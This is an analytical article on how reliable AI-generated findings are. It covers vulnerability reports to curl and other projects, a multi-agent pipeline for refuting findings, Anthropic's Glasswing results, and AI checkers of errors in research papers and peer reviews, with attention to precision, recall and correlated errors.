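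Eight weeks later, on March 27, 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions. This wider programme rewards people who find flaws in many open-source projects. HackerOne (2026), which runs it, explained that AI-assisted research has changed the balance between the number of findings and the capacity of open-source projects to fix them. Its notice doesn't mention invented reports.

This programme paid only for vulnerabilities that the maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and published, so invented flaws couldn't have earned a reward. But the maintainers still had to screen the reports, because anyone hoping for a reward had to send theirs to them first. The finder received 80% of the reward and the project 20%, although fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

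### Better reports, and more of them

After a short period on GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026. By late April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now used AI, but 15–16% described genuine vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and many more of the others described real bugs. The number of reports rose too. In May, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, put it at more than one a day. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two:

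| | Early July 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | about 2 | about 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Confirmed per week | 0.1 | 1 |
| Not confirmed per week | 1.9 | 6 |

Precision had tripled, but the team also received about three times as many reports a week that weren't vulnerabilities. These were less of a waste than before. In *Daniel's week* (April 11, 2026), Stenberg says that the team confirmed one of the week's seven reports, and that senders still tended to report ordinary bugs and, in several recent cases, unclear documentation. Such problems are worth fixing even if they don't affect security.

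Real vulnerabilities also take a lot of work, which even a perfect filter for invented flaws would not reduce. For each one, Stenberg writes a patch, finds out when the bug first appeared, and writes a detailed public advisory. By late May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

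Ending the bounty may have improved the reports by removing people who only wanted the money, but the models were also getting better. In a poll Stenberg calls unscientific, maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Git and many other projects told him they had seen the same trend, so the closure of curl's bounty can't be the whole explanation. HackerOne's chief executive also noticed better AI-assisted reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

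Over eight to ten months, scans of curl with the AI tools AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers AI-powered analysers significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional ones.

Even so, the workload was so heavy that curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. Refusing all reports eliminates false alarms but also reduces recall to zero. Stenberg doubted that attackers had gained from the break but acknowledged that nobody knew yet.

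By early October, a report of a serious flaw had led curl to bring its next release forward to October 14. The flaw is only the third since 2021 that curl has rated high severity, and the release will also fix 21 other vulnerabilities. If the report had arrived in July, it would have had to wait.

### Agents told to reject each finding

People who look for vulnerabilities with AI can also filter the findings before sending them. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a method that he developed over 31 days while searching for flaws in seven targets, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the C++ language standard. The final version works like this:

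1. Several agents search different parts of the code, each with different background information, such as a history of similar bugs. Each agent has to explain why its own finding might not be exploitable.
2. One agent argues that the flaw is real, and two others try to refute it. The opponents see the claim but not the argument for it. The finding survives if neither opponent can refute it from the code and the argument in its favour is plausible.
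3. Two advocates now face three opponents. One opponent gets the full record, one gets only the claim, and one, a stronger model, gets a selective summary.
4. An agent tests the finding by running code. Other agents check whether its severity rating is too high. They lowered the rating in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured.
5. A model from a different family, trained by another company, criticises the finding on the basis of a short summary.

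Giving the opponents different information is meant to keep them from adopting the advocate's reasoning, just as people are better off forming an opinion before they read an AI's critique. A person reviews whatever survives and can overrule the agents.

Agarwal started with about 171 possible security flaws. The agents rejected about 135 of them, or 79%, which left about 36. On the two projects where he used the finished method, they rejected 25 of 30. Outsiders have accepted at least 12 of the security findings. Four received a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and maintainers merged fixes for another eight. The other survivors may also be real, but 36 isn't the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. (The paper also gives a total of "36+" outcomes, which is a separate count that includes errors in the C++ standard and in compilers.)

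A high rejection rate doesn't show that the agents rejected the right findings. Agarwal didn't measure recall, and he didn't test how much each step contributed. He also ran the project alone and changed the method as he went.

At least one rejection was a mistake. The agents unanimously decided not to report a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought nobody could plausibly trigger it. Agarwal overruled them after an agent with a different assignment showed that somebody could, and the flaw became one of the four CVEs.

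### How one test overruled the agents

Before the test in step 4 became compulsory, Agarwal deployed more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, and they reported a flaw in how it handles encrypted messages. All ten agents assigned to review the claim confirmed it, including a stronger model acting as arbiter. (Elsewhere, Agarwal says that all 80 or more agents endorsed it.) Then another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. OpenSSL responded identically to two kinds of invalid message, which it would not have done if the flaw had been real.

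The agents had all assumed that something true of a genuine message would also be true of an altered one. Some had been told to attack the claim, but this didn't help because they shared the assumption.

The earlier examples of repeated checks treated each check's errors as independent. To see what happens when they aren't, suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate flaws are real, and that each reviewer endorses all the real ones and 24% of the invented ones. In one version, the reviewers make their mistakes independently. In the other, 5% of the invented flaws rest on an assumption that all the reviewers share, so these flaws fool everybody, and each reviewer independently endorses 20% of the rest. That also comes to 24% per reviewer. The table gives the share of unanimously endorsed flaws that are real:

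| Reviewers who all agree | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 79% | 48% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 51% |
| 80 | Over 99.99% | 51% |

When reviewers share some of their errors, the first few remove most of the invented flaws that don't fool everyone. After that, more reviewers add almost nothing, and 80 votes are no better than 10. Running a test can help much more because it doesn't depend on the assumption that misled the reviewers. If a test confirms all the real flaws and wrongly confirms 10% of the remaining invented ones, the share of reported flaws that are real rises from 51% to 91%.

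Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Agarwal cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. More capable models have more strongly correlated errors. A critic from another model family should still help, but it isn't fully independent. In Agarwal's project, such a critic rejected about five findings that had survived the earlier steps and found errors in three of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved.

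A test can be wrong too. One of Agarwal's tests seemed to confirm a leak in the encryption library wolfSSL, but it had detected a value that the test itself had computed. Failing to reproduce a flaw doesn't always refute it either, because the attempt may have used the wrong settings or input. The OpenSSL test was convincing because it checked for the specific difference that the claim predicted.

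Requiring reports to include a working test would also move much of the work of checking from the maintainers to the sender. Maintainers could run the test first instead of searching the code for a reason the claim is false.

### How many findings hold up under human checks

Anthropic has published results from a large human check of AI-found vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms checked most of a set of 1,752 of these, and Anthropic checked the rest:

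| Result of the check | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

Fewer than one in ten findings were invalid, but the model exaggerated the severity of more than a quarter. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the 1,752 findings. Precision could also be lower for the nearly 17,000 findings the model rated less severe.

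The same model did much worse on curl. Somebody with access to it scanned the code for Stenberg and sent him a report with five vulnerabilities that the model had labeled "confirmed". After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classified as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false.

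Five findings is a small sample, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each had a 90.6% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that at most one would be valid is under 0.1%. The two checks may have used different standards. A security firm that reproduces a documented limitation might call it a valid finding, while the maintainers call it intended behaviour. The base-rate effect probably matters too, because earlier scans had already removed many of curl's flaws, leaving fewer for Mythos to find. The 90.6% figure covers only findings that the model rated high or critical.

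Another review of curl had a similar result. According to *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026), an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. A week later, the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines Anthropic's public record of its Glasswing findings as it stood about five months after the project began. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the record. Maintainers had fixed 202 of these, and 245 had the status "withdrawn". Garrity therefore questions Anthropic's more recent claim that 91.4% of its findings are true positives.

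The record doesn't settle the question, because another 2,096 findings had gone to maintainers without a confirmed fix. The withdrawn findings make up 9% of the record, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure if nearly all the others are valid. But they make up 55% of the findings that had been fixed or withdrawn. That percentage may overstate the share of bad reports, because withdrawing one is probably quicker than fixing a real flaw.

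Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Exaggerated severity can do some of the same damage as an invented flaw, since maintainers will put other work aside for a report labeled critical.

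## AI checks for errors in research papers

A software maintainer can sometimes run a test to confirm whether a vulnerability exists. Errors in research papers can rarely be confirmed this way, and nobody has a complete list of the errors in a paper. Researchers can evaluate an AI checker by comparing its claims with a list of confirmed errors or by having experts judge every claim. One 2025 study used a list and measured a precision of 6% for the best model. Another used experts and measured 83%. The two studies tested different models, but their scoring also differed in almost every way.

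### How an incomplete answer key lowers precision

Suppose a paper contains five real errors, and its authors have published a correction for one of them. A checker reports four of the five, including the corrected one, and also invents one flaw. An expert who reads all five claims would put the precision at 80%. A program that only compares the claims with the published correction would calculate 20%. If the checker had instead found the four uncorrected errors and missed the corrected one, the program would calculate 0%.

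In general,

measured precision = true precision × share of the correct claims that are on the list

Recall counts only the listed errors, as in OpenAI's test with known issues, so new findings don't lower it.

### SPOT's 91 confirmed errors

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 known errors. They collected candidate errors from withdrawal notices and from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, and kept only those that the paper's authors had acknowledged. Authors corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32. SPOT lists only one error for 76 of the 83 papers.

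Models had to report every error they could find and say where it was. A claim counted as correct only if its location matched that of a listed error and GPT-4.1 judged that both descriptions referred to the same problem. Every other claim counted as a false alarm. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 6.1% precision and 21.1% recall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in recall, with 10.1%, and had 3.1% precision. These models date from spring 2025, so the scores are out of date.

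The percentages imply that o3 made roughly 315 claims, or nearly four per paper. With 91 errors on the list, a checker that made 315 claims couldn't have scored above 29% for precision, even if it had found every listed error and all its other claims were true. The rule can also penalise a correct claim twice. Son and colleagues acknowledge that an author's note may not cover every result that an error affects. If the note names a faulty lemma and the checker objects to the theorem that depends on it, the objection counts as a false alarm and the lemma counts as a miss.

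Still, o3 did invent flaws. It flagged a contradiction in a chemistry paper that gave the best acid concentration as 0.006–0.016 M (moles per litre) but used 0.2 M acid throughout. The lower figure was the concentration in the final mixture, and the higher one was the concentration before mixing. It also listed a comparison as missing from the paper when it was in a supplementary file that the model hadn't received.

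Experts who reviewed claims by o3 and Gemini found only one real error that wasn't on the list. Gemini had flagged a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres, a 10,000-fold difference. The published case studies include about 30 unmatched claims about three of the papers. If one in 30 of o3's unmatched claims was correct, its precision would rise only from 6% to about 9%, so the short list probably isn't the main reason for its low score.

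That evidence is thin, though, and the experts' discussion doesn't cover every claim. For example, both models reported that one paper gave the same untreated film two conductivities that differed by a factor of about 35. The experts don't explain why this isn't an error.

### Newer results on the same papers

Recall seems to have improved a lot since then. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which have 29 listed errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 errors (55.2%) in a single pass. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs the same model many times, found 26 errors (89.7%). PAT splits a paper into sections, uses more computing on the difficult ones, and has a final agent merge the results and search the web for signs of hallucination,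 such as references that don't exist.

Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 21.1% next to these figures, which exaggerates the progress. That figure covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, where o3 found nothing even in four attempts. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 found 62.6% within four attempts. In the newer test, any logically equivalent description of an error also counted as correct. Most of the papers date from 2024, so a 2026 model may have seen some of the retraction notices during training.

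The new results don't include precision, even though repeated passes tend to produce more false alarms as well as find more real errors. PAT's final agent is supposed to remove the false alarms, but the test doesn't show how many remain.

### Having people check every finding

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. One pass looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and another tries to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 54% of the alleged mistakes were in mathematics, 31% in the text, 9% in tables or figures, and 5% in cross-references.

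To measure precision, the researchers chose 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake. They read all 316 of its claims about these papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Some confirmed mistakes were serious, such as an invalid step that undermined three of a paper's four main theoretical results. Others were small, such as a number of training steps given as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 substantive, and precision would be 27% if only those counted.

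The readers were the study's own authors, and only one of them seems to have read each paper. Precision could also differ in papers where the checker had found nothing substantive.

Many false alarms came from the software that converts papers to plain text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, so the checker flagged a formula that was correct in the original. Son and colleagues had the same trouble with a mathematics paper that its authors had withdrawn. Both o3 and Gemini reported errors that the conversion had introduced. After the researchers improved the conversion, o3 reported no errors in the paper. Unusual notation caused other false alarms. GPT-5 flagged a paper's use of the letter Z for a list of probabilities, although the paper had clearly defined it.

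To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues inserted mistakes into papers, as OpenAI had done with code for CriticGPT. They made three altered copies of each of five papers they had co-written and put six mistakes in each copy, 90 in all. The checker found 60.0% of them on average, ranging from 54% for cross-references to 67% for mathematics. If it finds natural mistakes at the same rate, and 83.2% of all its claims are right, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes. A list based on published corrections would include very few of those mistakes.

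### Why 6% and 83% aren't comparable

| | SPOT | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5, with a second pass to remove false alarms |
| Papers | Ten fields, many figures | AI research |
| Errors that count | Those that led to a correction or retraction | Any objective mistake, even a wrong cross-reference |
| Countable errors per paper | 1.1 | Perhaps 6.5 |
| Judge of each claim | GPT-4.1, using the list | The study's authors |

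A claim is more likely to match an error when the paper has more countable errors, which is the base-rate effect again. As a rough example, suppose each of Bianchi and colleagues' 60 papers had one error on a SPOT-style list, and the checker found 60% of those errors. Then 36 of its 316 claims would match the list, for a precision of 11%, although the same claims had a precision of 83% under Bianchi and colleagues' own scoring.

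GPT-5 may well be much more precise than o3, given how many of o3's claims the experts rejected. But these studies can't show how large the difference is. Measuring it would require running both models on the same papers and having experts judge every claim without knowing which model made it.

### Publishing a finding under an author's name

In 2024, a paper with a simple arithmetic error led many people to throw out their black plastic kitchen utensils. The mistake inspired Steve Newman to start The Black Spatula Project, an open effort to test how well language models catch errors in published research. According to Heise's *No more calculation errors?*, checking a paper cost between 15 cents and several dollars, and about 10% of the results were false alarms. YesNoError, a similar project with links to cryptocurrency, had measured its false positives on only about 100 mathematical errors,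 according to ArnoldIT's *AI Checks Professors Work* (2025).

Even a fairly precise checker reports many false errors when it is run on thousands of papers. If 83.2% of all the findings in Bianchi and colleagues' study were right, nearly 2,000 findings across the 2,500 papers they checked would still be wrong. Their published examples paraphrase the papers and leave out the titles, which protects the authors if a finding is wrong.

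An invented flaw in a private report takes the author time to check. If it appears in public next to the author's name, readers may believe it, and the author has to defend the paper to people who can't easily judge the dispute. OpenAI's rule for posting review comments can be used to show how this changes the confidence needed to report a flaw. Suppose that catching a real error saves 10 hours of work, checking a claim takes one hour, and a false claim made in private does no further harm. The claim is then worth reporting if it is more than 10% likely to be right. If publishing a false claim does damage equivalent to 40 hours of work, the threshold rises to 82%.

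The damage may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Newman warned in his newsletter, *Am I Stronger Yet?*, that a particular researcher's writing style might trigger many false positives. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* says that some researchers worry about damage to reputations, but little published evidence shows how wrongly accused authors have responded. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI is now finding faults in decades-old papers, whose authors may no longer be around to reply.

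### Private feedback and official reviews

Authors seem quite tolerant of false criticism when only they can see it. Jayaram and colleagues offered private PAT reviews to people about to submit papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. PAT, which then used an older Gemini model, reviewed more than 4,700 submissions.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
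|---|---|---|
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Feedback mostly or very helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

At least a quarter of respondents found the feedback helpful without considering it mostly factual. One of the most common complaints was about false claims that a proof was wrong. Responses covered fewer than one in five submissions, and the authors who answered may not be typical.

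An official review has higher stakes because the people deciding whether to accept the paper can read it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. Authors and committee members rated both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews at identifying technical errors, but considered them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22), and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

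These ratings are opinions, and authors may dismiss a valid criticism of their own work as an error. Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, but the survey doesn't show whether the criticism that changed it was correct. Biswas and colleagues also inserted errors into published papers. The full system caught 64% of them and a single prompt caught 43%, but the researchers didn't count the false claims. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers for another AI conference, ICLR 2025, didn't support official AI reviews.

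In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. This took 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from unfamiliarity with a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers and their supplements, or treating minor issues as serious.

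Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average, compared with 8.8 in the human reviews. The limit presumably improved the AI reviewers' precision, so longer AI reviews might not have scored as well.

The study also shows that a human review is an incomplete answer key. On average, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points in another's review, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. A benchmark that used the human reviews as its answer key would count all of these criticisms as false alarms, including the correct ones. It would also give a second human reviewer a low score.
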